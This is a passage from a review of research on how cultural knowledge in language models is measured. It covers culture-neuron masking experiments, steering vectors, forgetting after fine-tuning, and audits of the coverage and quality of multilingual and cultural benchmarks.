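On religion and corruption, the models mostly matched the human consensus but agreed with one another more than people do. On science and technology, they agreed with one another on answers that often differed from the human ones. On happiness in the homogeneous countries, they agreed with one another less than people do. A comparison of averages would have missed the excess agreement on religion, because the models' typical answers matched the human ones.

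The extra consensus may partly come from the sample of models. The 60 answer sets came from only ten models, five of them from the Qwen family, so they are likely to agree more than answers from 60 independent respondents would. The matching rule is also coarse because it rounds each consensus answer to the nearest option, so 1.6 and 2.4 count as a match while 2.4 and 2.6 don't.

In some subjects, models had higher competence scores than the average person. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge, since the score measures only closeness to the majority pattern. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score very well but misrepresent everyone in the country who disagreed with it.

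### Whether values are an ability

These studies partly measure how well a model knows people's opinions, which is factual knowledge much like that measured by factual cultural tests. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with almost 40% of Americans. A model asked for these figures can be right or wrong, and a stronger model will presumably be right more often. Asking a model to imagine ten random people also partly tests this knowledge, although the model has to infer the country from the language.

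A model might know both percentages exactly and still give the same advice to a user who is considering an abortion in Copenhagen as to one in Texas, because its developer trained it to. The values behind such advice are a disposition, like a person's politics or religion, and there is no reason to expect them to improve with general ability. Stated values may not even predict behaviour well. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which models' stated values correlated at less than 0.3 with their choices in a donation task.

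Higher scores on a disposition aren't always better either. In a country where most people condemn homosexuality, a model that matched the country's values perfectly would condemn it too, and that would not help a gay user there. The respect scores in *AdaCultureSafe* raise a similar difficulty. In one of its requests, the model is told to argue that Brazil's custom of greeting with kisses puts pressure on people who would rather not take part. A student could reasonably want such an essay, but a model that writes it risks losing marks for disrespect.

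A weak correlation between value alignment and a general benchmark is therefore poor evidence for a separate cultural ability, even when both measurements are reliable. Researchers could test for such an ability by asking models to predict what share of each population holds a view and scoring the predictions against the survey. Higher scores would then mean more accurate predictions, so researchers could compare them with MMLU scores as they would for any other knowledge test.

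## Experiments that switch off or train parts of a model

Comparing scores across models can't fully separate cultural knowledge from general ability, because strong models usually have more of both. Changing a single model and testing it before and after avoids this problem. If switching off part of a model makes it much worse at answering questions about Korean snacks but doesn't affect its reading comprehension, the two abilities must depend on partly different parts of the model, even if scores on the two correlate closely across models.

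These experiments can still leave it unclear what the affected part does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an intervention can change a model's output as predicted without confirming the proposed explanation of how the unaltered model works. For example, switching off a part may stop a model from doing a task even if the part has no specific role in that task, just as removing a fuse stops an oven from baking.

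### How to find culture neurons

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on six open models. Each model has several dozen layers, and each layer has an attention module, which moves information between the tokens of the prompt, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which seems to do much of the factual recall. A neuron is one of the numbers that these modules compute for each token. In an MLP, it helps determine how strongly the module adds one learned pattern to its output, and setting it to zero removes that pattern. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has about 1.1 million neurons of the types the team examined.

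Switching off each neuron in turn would take about a million runs per question. The team instead estimated every neuron's effect at once with an attribution score:

$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial n}$$

Here n is the neuron's activation value and P is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The derivative is the rate at which P changes with n. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and P rises by 0.03 for each unit of activation, setting the neuron to zero should lower P by about 0.06. For each question, the researchers used the neuron's highest score on any token, because only a few words in a question relate to culture. When they averaged over all tokens instead, the method selected neurons that had little effect.

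The questions came from BLEnD, the collection that Ousidhoum and colleagues later extended. It covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions. The team used questions about food, sport and work to find the neurons, and kept those about education, family and holidays for testing.

Some high-scoring neurons might only help a model handle multiple-choice questions or read country names, so the team built two control datasets. The first contains the options and format instructions from the BLEnD items, without the questions. The researchers subtracted each neuron's score on these items from its score on the full ones. The second, CountryRC, consists of short passages whose answer is a country named in the text. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one, and the model must say where he went. The researchers discarded the 1% of neurons that scored highest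 on these passages. When they skipped this step, masking the selected neurons (setting them to zero) cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on such passages to almost zero, whereas with it the masked models scored 96% and 100%.

The neurons that remained, which Yamamoto and colleagues call culture-general, made up less than 1% of the total in every model. Gemma 3 12B had 8,087 of them, or about 0.7%.

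### What the models lost

The table shows accuracy before and after masking. CulturalBench has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on 45 countries. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 78.1 → 62.0 | 79.7 → 75.1 | 78.0 → 78.7 |
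| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 → 40.0 | 81.3 → 69.8 | 80.9 → 79.3 | 78.3 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 76.9 → 57.1 | 81.8 → 75.2 | 79.9 → 78.7 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 78.3 → 57.7 | 80.4 → 70.6 | 78.6 → 77.0 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 71.7 → 56.8 | 79.7 → 71.9 | 78.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 70.5 → 36.9 | 76.7 → 52.0 | 73.9 → 69.4 |

Random guessing scores 25% on the two cultural tests and 20% on CommonsenseQA. Gemma 3 12B lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing on BLEnD, 30% of it on CulturalBench and 8% of it on CommonsenseQA. Masking the same number of random neurons lowered its average scores by at most one point.

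The separation is much less clean in Llama, which lost 44% of its advantage on CommonsenseQA. Its score on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, fell from 64.4% to 48.6%, about the level of guessing. Masking random neurons also lowered Llama's performance, but its CommonsenseQA score then fell only to 72.8%. Yamamoto and colleagues note that CommonsenseQA includes some cultural questions, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular (Great Britain). Those questions may explain a few points of the 25-point loss on CommonsenseQA, but hardly all of it.

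Part of the large drop on BLEnD probably comes from the question format. BLEnD also has short-answer questions, which the team asked in each culture's own language. On these, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 42.8%, a loss of about a sixth of its correct answers. If masking had erased two thirds of the model's knowledge of these topics, short-answer accuracy should have fallen much more. The change of language may also explain some of the difference, since the team used English questions to find the neurons.

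The effect on norms and values was smaller. Scores on NormAd's etiquette stories fell by 6 to 10 points in all six models. On a test where models predict survey answers from a person's country, four models did worse, but Phi-4 and Falcon3 did slightly better.

### Cultural understanding or factual recall

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons mainly encode cultural concepts rather than general knowledge. Their general comparison tests can't establish this, because two of the three, MRPC and QNLI, provide all the necessary information in the prompt. The third, CommonsenseQA, depends mostly on knowledge from training, and in every model scores fell further on it than on the other two. The neurons may therefore help recall specific facts of any kind. Common sense could be less affected than cultural knowledge because training text repeats it so often.

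A test of rare facts with no cultural content would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could ask Gemma which of four metals melts at the lowest temperature, or which of four moons orbits Neptune. The questions should have the same format as BLEnD's, and the unaltered model should score about the same on them. If Gemma still answered about 64% of them correctly after masking, the neurons would be specific to culture. If its score fell to about 38%, they would be neurons for recalling facts. It would also be useful to mask the neurons that matter most for the questions about metals and moons, and check whether Gemma can still answer those about snacks.

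The team's results for individual neurons fit the recall explanation fairly well. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 29% of the questions the model answered confidently, and these came from many countries and topics. A neuron that made the model use the local context should have helped with most of them. Yamamoto and colleagues also infer that such neurons encode particular concepts.

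Some evidence suggests that models use some of the same neurons for cultural knowledge and etiquette. When the researchers used NormAd instead of BLEnD to find neurons, they got 7,989, of which 1,347 were also in the BLEnD set. Two random sets of this size would share fewer than 100. However, any two tests that require some recall might overlap this much, so the lack of a comparison with non-cultural facts is a limitation here too.

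Kang and colleagues found that the neurons active in a model differ more from one custom to another when it is asked questions about the customs than when it is given provocative requests about them. They suggest that models store cultural facts separately but learn respect as a general rule, which would explain why training on Chinese customs made a model more respectful towards every country. But they measured only which neurons were active, not whether the answers depended on them.

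### Neurons for single countries

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to a single country. They kept neurons whose score for that country was at least half a standard deviation above the average for all 16 places. Then they masked each country's neurons and ranked the places by how much accuracy fell. The table shows average ranks over the six models, where 1 is the largest fall and an unaffected place would average about 8.5.

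| Masked neurons | Most affected | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | China (1.0) | Spain (3.7) | Azerbaijan (5.7) |
| Indonesia | Indonesia (1.2) | West Java (2.0) | Nigeria (7.0) |
| Iran | Iran (3.5) | Indonesia (4.0) | Azerbaijan (4.8) |
| Mexico | Mexico (1.2) | Spain (3.8) | Indonesia (4.0) |
| South Korea | South Korea (1.0) | China (4.3) | Indonesia (5.3) |
| Spain | Spain (2.0) | UK (3.2) | Mexico (4.3) |
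| UK | UK (1.2) | Spain (3.2) | USA (5.2) |
| USA | USA (1.7) | UK (5.7) | Indonesia and Mexico (6.3) |

Masking the neurons associated with a country always hurt answers about that country most, which is good evidence that models store some local knowledge separately. The researchers also conclude that the damage spreads to related cultures, such as from Mexico to Spain, or from Indonesia to its province of West Java. But masking Chinese neurons hurt answers about Spain far more than answers about South Korea (10.8), and masking Mexican neurons hurt answers about Indonesia almost as much as answers about Spain. Answers about Spain and Indonesia may be easy to disrupt, in which case shared history explains less of the link between Mexico and Spain than it seems to.

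Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three models that answer questions about pictures, such as one of tilgul, an Indian sweet made of sesame and jaggery. For each of 25 cultural groups, they switched off 1% of the MLP neurons, which mostly harmed answers about that group. Every question was in English, so the result can't come from neurons that handle a particular language. But they compared each culture with other cultures, not with general knowledge, so the result supports separate stores of local facts rather than a general cultural ability.

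### Language neurons and culture neurons

An earlier study tried to separate culture from language directly. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, recorded how often each neuron had a positive activation on Wikipedia text in six languages. They turned these frequencies into shares p that add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{6} p_k \ln p_k$$

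A neuron that is active equally often in all six languages has an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79, while one active only in Danish has an entropy of 0. The researchers classed the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons. To find culture neurons, they repeated the procedure with texts about six cultures, including proverbs, survey statements and stories. They then removed the language neurons from this set, which left an average of 56.7% of it as what they call pure culture neurons. Masking these raised perplexity on texts from the matching culture and had little effect on texts from the other cultures.

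Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce this result in Gemma 3 12B. Only 60 of 412 Danish culture neurons and 80 of 477 German ones remained after they excluded the language neurons. Masking the remaining neurons barely changed perplexity or scores on cultural questions. The researchers suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons handle language. This is plausible because the cultural texts include slang and dialect, which Wikipedia mostly lacks, so excluding the neurons for Wikipedia German would not exclude those for informal German. However, the replication used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, whereas the original study used the base version, and settings such as text length may also have differed.

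Namazifard and Galke also report that no culture neurons were common to all six cultures. Their method excludes neurons that are equally active for every culture, because these have high entropy, so this result doesn't contradict the finding of culture-general neurons.

### Facts that models know but don't use

Other interventions suggest that models often encode local facts that they don't use in their answers. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan. On questions about likely names, cities and customs, Gemma 2 27B scored 22 points higher when asked in English with the user's country stated than when asked in the local language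 without it. Ambiguity explains part of the gap, since someone who writes in French may not live in France.

The researchers used a steering vector to bring out this knowledge without naming the country. They averaged a model's activations on prompts with cultural context, subtracted the average for prompts without it, and added the difference to the activations on new prompts. A vector built from questions about people's names also improved answers about their cities. The researchers found preliminary evidence that a single vector could shift answers towards whichever culture matched the language of the prompt. This is the closest these experiments come to finding a general cultural skill, although the vector affects which facts a model uses rather than how many it knows.

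Steering has had modest effects on cultural benchmarks. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), average gains were below half a percentage point, and steering some layers made answers worse. *YaPO* (2026) finds that steering a model towards particular cultures leaves its MMLU scores almost unchanged. This result is consistent with cultural behaviour being separate from general knowledge, but it doesn't show that the two rely on separately stored facts.

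*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested whether 18 open models could name figures such as the sun god in ten mythologies. On average, the models produced the expected name 26% of the time but picked it from ten options 67% of the time. Gemma 4 31B produced it 43% of the time and picked it 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that the main problem is producing the name, not a lack of cultural knowledge.

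The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the names marked wrong are defensible. The stored answer for the supreme sky god of Norse mythology is Thor, so a model that answers Odin gets no credit, even though Odin is the chief sky god according to the paper. In the multiple-choice version, Thor is the only Norse option. People also recognise names more easily than they recall them, so the result may have little to do with culture. Still, like the repeated attempts on MSQA, it suggests that a wrong short answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact.

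### Training on general tasks

Training a model on a general task can lower its cultural scores, depending on which parameters are updated. This suggests that cultural and general tests may rely on some of the same parts of the model. Yamamoto and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on QNLI or MRPC while updating only about 10% of its parameters. In one version, they updated the seven MLP modules with the most culture-general neurons, all in the early to middle layers. In the other, they updated modules with no such neurons, mostly in the deepest layers. At a moderate learning rate, scores on the trained task improved in both versions, but cultural scores fell in the first and hardly changed in the second.

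The result depends on the learning rate. Both versions kept their cultural scores at a lower rate, but the scores eventually fell at a higher one. The researchers also didn't test whether the model forgot rare non-cultural facts. The middle MLP modules may store facts of all kinds, so updating them could have erased facts about chemistry as easily as facts about food. Fine-tuning often damages unrelated abilities anyway. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

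A larger study provides limited evidence that culture is especially easy to forget. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted questions that models answered correctly before further training but not after, and corrected for lucky guesses. When Qwen2.5 14B was trained to follow instructions, it forgot the answers to 14.0% of the culture questions, compared with 4.5% in science and technology. But the culture category contains only sports understanding and movie recommendation, two of the English tasks behind the low cultural overlap that Wu and colleagues reported. The model also forgot 23.4% of the general-knowledge answers, so the loss wasn't specific to culture. The researchers also grouped tests partly by how similarly models forgot them, which makes differences between categories look sharper.

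### Training on cultural data

Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, trained a model on cultural material. They took facts about people, places, foods and buildings in 42 countries from the database Wikidata and turned them into roughly 22 million questions, in 39 languages, about images. They then trained Pangea-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on part of this collection to create CulturalPangea.

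| Test | Pangea-7B | CulturalPangea |
|---|---|---|
| CVQA (cultural questions) | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| MaRVL (cultural reasoning) | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| ALM-Bench (cultural questions) | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| MERLIN (recognising entities) | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| MaXM (general questions) | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| M3Exam (school exams) | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| XM100 (image captions) | 29.7 | 36.9 |

Nyandwi and colleagues report an average gain of 5 points after training, with no loss of general skill. The largest gain by far, 15.1 points, was in recognising entities, the skill closest to the training data. This would be expected if the model mainly learned local facts. Scores on the three tests of cultural understanding rose by only 2.5 points on average, less than scores on the school exams.

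CulturalPangea may have kept its general skills because the researchers mixed 5.8 million general and multilingual examples into the training data. These examples, or more training on questions about images, could also explain some of the gains. The paper doesn't compare CulturalPangea with a model given the same amount of extra training on non-cultural facts.

CulturalPangea also improved on ALM-Bench in 17 languages that were missing from the cultural training data. Facts about Japan can't directly help with questions about an unrelated country, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps how to identify what a picture shows or how to phrase an answer. To help identify the cause, researchers could train one copy of a model on facts about Japan and another on an equal number of facts about an unrelated subject, such as minerals. If the facts about Japan improved answers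 about Mexico and the facts about minerals didn't, that would be evidence for a cultural ability that carries over between countries.

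## Which cultures and languages the benchmarks cover

The signature study found that cultural benchmarks overlap unusually little, but this doesn't show that together they cover many places and subjects. Overlap only describes how models' results on existing tests relate to one another, so it can't show which places and subjects have no test.

### Low overlap and coverage

Five tests of everyday life, one each for Sweden, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and Iran, could have scores that barely correlate and still leave about 190 of the world's roughly 195 countries untested. Adding a test for Norway would improve coverage but might raise the average correlation, because models that do well on the Swedish test would probably do well on the Norwegian one too. A test with a random answer key would lower the average correlation without improving coverage.

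High overlap doesn't make a test unnecessary either. Here are invented scores for four models on two tests about Kenya.

| Model | Kenyan food | Kenyan land law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 55 |
| B | 85 | 48 |
| C | 79 | 41 |
| D | 70 | 33 |

The rank correlation is 1, so the food test is enough to choose the best model. But a farmer with a boundary dispute couldn't tell from the food test that even this model gets almost half of the legal questions wrong. Some test makers separate subjects within one country. Vintar and colleagues describe a Polish test, PLCC, whose 600 questions fall into six categories, including history, geography and grammar. In 2025, even the largest models did only moderately well on its grammar and vocabulary questions.

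If cultural tests are reliable but their scores correlate weakly, a score on one can't stand in for a score on another. Measuring coverage requires counting what the questions are about. One way is to draw a grid with a row for each country and a column for each subject, then count the cells that contain enough good questions. With 195 countries and 14 subjects, the grid has 2,730 cells. Five tests that each cover one country and three subjects fill 15 of them, or about 0.5%, however strongly their scores correlate.

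### Languages and origins

The largest census of benchmarks so far is in *The Bitter Lesson*, which also compared benchmarks with users' votes. Wu and colleagues classified 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain labelled test data in languages other than English. So many multilingual tests include English that it still came first, with nearly 1,000 appearances, even though they excluded English-only benchmarks. Chinese, Spanish, French and German also rank near the top.

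The paper's abstract describes these benchmarks as coming "from 148 countries". These are the countries of the institutions that made the datasets, not of the cultures the datasets test, so a Swahili test written at a German university counts towards Germany. Five countries (China, India, Germany, the UK and the US) account for at least 40% of the benchmarks, and China's share grew from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024.

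Benchmarks more often cover subjects for which text is easy to collect. News supplies 17.0% of the benchmarks, social media 13.3% and Wikipedia 9.6%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law. The census excludes translation datasets and tests with images, and it ends before most of the benchmarks in the previous sections appeared.

According to the census, 61.4% of the benchmarks contain no translation, 13.2% use human translation, and most of the rest use machine translation. A newer audit, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It examined 51 benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages and found that 56% of the material is translated from English, 36% is originally written in the target language, and 8% is partly adapted.

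The two results are compatible because the census counts papers, while the audit counts each combination of dataset and language. If nine teams each write an original test in one language and a tenth translates an English test into 30 languages, nine of the ten papers (90%) are original, but 30 of the 39 combinations (77%) are translations. Counting combinations better reflects what a speaker of a particular language will find. However, the audit's 51 benchmarks were hand-picked, so its 56% may not hold for the whole field.

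The audit's 219 languages are about 3% of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. Many have very little material. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 48 appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check those results against a second test. (They give this share as 36% in one place and 37% in another, but 48 out of 219 is 22%.) South America and Oceania have almost no coverage. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of originally written material because several collections were built for African languages.

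The range of tasks is just as uneven. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests in a median of 14 of the audit's 15 task categories, while the 160 languages with the fewest typically have tests in one to three. In the lowest-resource group among these, translation and text classification (which includes sentiment analysis) make up more than half of the material, and coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. A model could therefore pass every available test in one of these languages even if no one has checked whether it gives dangerous advice in that language.

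### Countries and subjects

A benchmark can cover a culture without covering its language. The audit found no language from the Oceanic family, which includes Samoan, Tongan and Fijian. The benchmark in *The Culture Within* covers 75 countries and territories, including Samoa, Tonga and Fiji, but its questions about these three are in English. They can test whether a model knows Samoan etiquette, but not whether it can explain that etiquette in Samoan.

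The 75 countries make up a little over a third of the world's countries, but roughly four fifths of the world's people live in them. The list includes nine African countries but none in West Africa, so Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, is missing. This may be because the benchmark draws on the Australian *Cultural Atlas*, which presumably concentrates on places that matter to Australians. NormAd also covers 75 countries from the same source, so the two benchmarks together probably cover far fewer than 150.

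Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, provide the material for a much finer grid. They labelled 277 cultural benchmarks by language, region and 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, artefacts and several kinds of values. They applied the same categories to web text from 5,954 combinations of language and region, such as Arabic in Egypt, which gives a grid of more than 83,000 cells. The grid can show whether people write much online about a subject that no benchmark tests. If they do, researchers could build a test from existing text; otherwise, they would have to ask people who live in the region.

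The web side of the grid is approximate. The researchers inferred each page's region from its address, which worked for only 25.6% of the 30.9 billion documents. Pages on .com addresses are often hard to assign to a region. The categories are also broad. For example, American restaurant dining counts as "concepts" and Egyptian sports media as "context". A filled cell therefore doesn't guarantee that the text mentions the customs a test covers.

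### What the questions are about

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show what it contains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages, designed mainly for comparisons in English and Korean. A 7-billion-parameter model labels each question by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. In a check, its labels matched existing ones 87% of the time for subject and 99% for cultural content.

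The mix of subjects differs between tests with similar names. More than half of the questions in the English MMLU concern the humanities and social sciences, whereas 76.1% of those in KMMLU, a Korean counterpart drawn from local exams, concern science and technology. This can change which model looks better. Suppose that, in either language, model A gets 80% right in science and technology and 60% in other subjects, and model B does the reverse. On a Korean test with 76% science and technology, A scores about 75% and B about 65%. On an English test with 40%, A scores 68% and B scores 72%. Someone who compared the two rankings might conclude that B is weak in Korean, although the rankings differ only because of the mix of subjects.

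In BenchHub's tests of 15 open models, nearly 30% of model pairs changed order between questions on science and questions on art and sports. The typical model's rank varied by five places across the six subject areas, but by only two between questions about a particular culture and all others. This difference is partly due to the number of categories, since the gap between a model's best and worst rank tends to grow as categories are added. Still, these results show no sign that cultural content reorders models more than a change of subject does.

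The paper also reports that 65.1% of the English questions fall outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. For example, a general question-answering set contains questions about Indian currency and a Chinese spice powder. Researchers who need cultural questions could therefore find some in existing tests. But the percentage is weak evidence about a typical benchmark, because two large collections, one on software tool use and one on social bias, supply more than half of the English questions in the paper's list and may account for much of the mismatch.

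Some benchmarks share questions. BenchHub's English part has 285 pairs of near-identical questions from different benchmarks, almost all of them exact copies. About 100 of these pairs have one question from MMLU and one from the American section of SeaEval, a suite that includes cultural tests. The 285 pairs are negligible among hundreds of thousands of questions, but SeaEval contributes only 275 questions to the collection. In a test this small, copied questions exaggerate the amount of cultural content and raise the test's correlation with MMLU.

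### SimpleQA and the Arena's users

A test can have many questions about a country and still cover very little of it. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the English fact test that Chen and colleagues compared with MSQA. They counted 362 questions (8.4%) about the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. They traced this cluster to a single contributor. All other countries in the Global South together account for 234 questions, or 5.4% of the benchmark.

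These counts are more informative than the audit's main score, a "cultural responsiveness deficit". Zahra and colleagues rated each question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, such as whether only English-language archives can supply the answer and whether the question excludes oral knowledge. SimpleQA questions averaged 1.78 out of 12. Every question scored exactly 1 on the English-archives dimension, so more than half of the average is a constant.

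The researchers also wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. These questions averaged 0.64. The researchers gave all 50 a 0 on the archive dimension, which accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference between the two sets.

Most of the remaining score reflects the form of the questions rather than their cultural content. One of the worst ratings, 7 points, went to a question about the year in which a future president of Pakistan became speaker of its National Assembly. Questions about the Global South had a higher average deficit than those about the Global North, so SimpleQA could improve its score by deleting its questions about Pakistan and Nigeria. (The groups in this comparison add up to 4,326 even though the paper describes the Colombian questions as excluded, so those questions must have ended up in one of the other groups.)

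The ratings are also unreliable. An automatic rule produced them, and two people independently coded 52 questions as a check. Even after the coders discussed their disagreements, they agreed less often than expected by chance on two dimensions. One of these was whether a question ignores the Global South or views it through a colonial lens. The paper acknowledges that both dimensions need more work.

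The second half of the audit is about whose preferences determine the rankings on Chatbot Arena. In a sample of 600 conversations from the site, 76.3% of the prompts were in English, while an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Zahra and colleagues conclude that the Arena ranks what "English-speaking early adopters prefer".

The data can't show who votes in the Arena today, because the sample consists of conversations, not votes, and comes from a dataset published in 2023. Language is also a poor guide to where users live, because many people in India or Nigeria write to chatbots in English. Wu and colleagues used the Arena's separate ratings for some languages, on which English-speaking users have much less influence. The concern is reasonable for the overall ranking, but testing it would require data on the voters.

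### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Counting countries assumes that each has one culture, an assumption that *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) rejects. Anthropologists see culture as something that people practise, dispute and change, and national borders often cut across it. The paper criticises SeaExam, a Southeast Asian test, for grouping Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE for treating Arabic as equivalent to Middle Eastern culture.

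*XL-SafetyBench* pairs each of its ten countries with one main language, so its scores can't separate how well a model knows the country from how well it knows the language. The benchmark's developers plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

Treating countries as units also distorts any measure of coverage. In a grid of countries, India and Malta each have one row. A test based on the habits of middle-class Delhi could fill India's row while missing most of the country's 1.4 billion people. Adding rows for regions, religions or generations would help, but it would lower the measured coverage even though the tests hadn't changed. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the grid is described.

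AlKhamissi and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which benchmarks frame culture. Some treat it as knowledge, such as facts about food and holidays. Others, such as NormAd, treat it as preference, meaning shared attitudes and judgments of what is acceptable. A few treat it as dynamics, or how people speak and behave in a particular situation. The rest treat it as bias and test whether a model repeats stereotypes about a group. The researchers find that most prominent benchmarks concentrate on knowledge and preference. There may therefore be several quizzes about a country's food but no test of whether a model can recognise a polite refusal there.

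The paper identifies six recurring weaknesses in the benchmarks it analysed. The most common, found in all but one of them, is reliance on online sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are mostly urban and Western. The others are using countries as stand-ins for cultures, treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole group, reducing moral judgment to survey scales, assuming that everyone in a culture agrees, and removing the context from a situation.

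The paper's table is useful as a list of problems but not as a measure of how common they are. The researchers chose the benchmarks by hand and don't claim the selection is representative. The paper refers to 20 benchmarks, but the table lists 21, including CoCo-LM, which is a method for training language models rather than a benchmark. The table marks only six benchmarks as treating countries as cultures, but the true number is probably higher, because NormAd is unmarked even though it organises its etiquette stories by country.

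### Faulty questions

Faulty questions can make coverage look better than it is. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) checked samples from 12 benchmarks in Icelandic, a language with fewer than half a million speakers. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The table shows the four machine-translated benchmarks, two of which are versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions. The last column gives the agreement between the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

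| Test | Questions checked | Valid | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 250 | 0% | 0.22 |
| MMLU | 28 | under 10% | 0.31 |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | 112 | 20% | 0.39 |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | 112 | 55% | 0.61 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, produced both Icelandic versions of ARC, so the large difference between them must come from how the developers used it or what they did with its output. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, seems to have replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, which turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about the process Pasteur invented. In EuroEval's version, one question is just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Even a perfect translation would have tested little about Iceland. For example, one question asks why Nevada gets so little rain.

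People translated the common-sense test WinoGrande and adapted it to Iceland, and the sample from this version contained no severely flawed questions. But a test described as human-translated can still contain translation errors. Belebele's developers say that fluent experts translated it without machine translation, yet in one question the correct answer, the country Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

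Some of the 80% of questions labelled "flawed" in EuroEval's ARC may still be useful, because the label includes spelling and grammar mistakes, and a model may well answer a clumsily worded question correctly. The annotators also knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter, and they often disagreed about how serious a flaw was. The study didn't measure whether the flaws change the ranking of models. But if only the valid questions count, EuroEval's ARC shrinks from 1,116 questions to about 220, which a count of datasets wouldn't show.

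Several of the 12 Icelandic tests are also similar to each other. In three, the model has to identify whether a sentence contains an error, and three others take their questions or answers from Wikipedia. Results on similar tests provide less information about a model than results on the same number of more varied tests would.

### Definitions and sampling

Measuring how much of a culture a test covers requires a definition of what belongs to that culture. Bean and colleagues audited 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% define what they measure, but that 47.8% of these definitions are contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. The audit covers benchmarks in general, and the share may well be lower for cultural ones, since anthropologists disagree about what culture is.

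A definition also has to guide the choice of questions. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easy to get, supplied all the questions in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the questions in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% drew any questions at random from a defined set, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

Random sampling lets researchers draw conclusions about questions that aren't in the test. Suppose they list 5,000 facts that Swedish adults commonly know and draw 500 of them at random. A model that gets 70% right probably knows between 66% and 74% of the full list. If they instead take 500 questions from a quiz site, a score of 70% applies only to those questions, and the margin of error can't account for subjects the site leaves out. The Colombian founding dates in SimpleQA show how far a single contributor's choices can skew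 a test. Adding more founding dates wouldn't test whether a model knows other things about Colombia, such as what people there eat for breakfast.

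## Choosing and reporting tests fairly

When a company releases a model, it decides which tests to run and how to summarise the scores. These decisions can hide the model's poor performance in a particular language even when every test is sound.

### What developers report

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on its own testing, with each new Claude model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has over 200 pages, about two of which cover languages other than English. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU, the translated version of MMLU. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The card doesn't break down either result by language, although it says elsewhere that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

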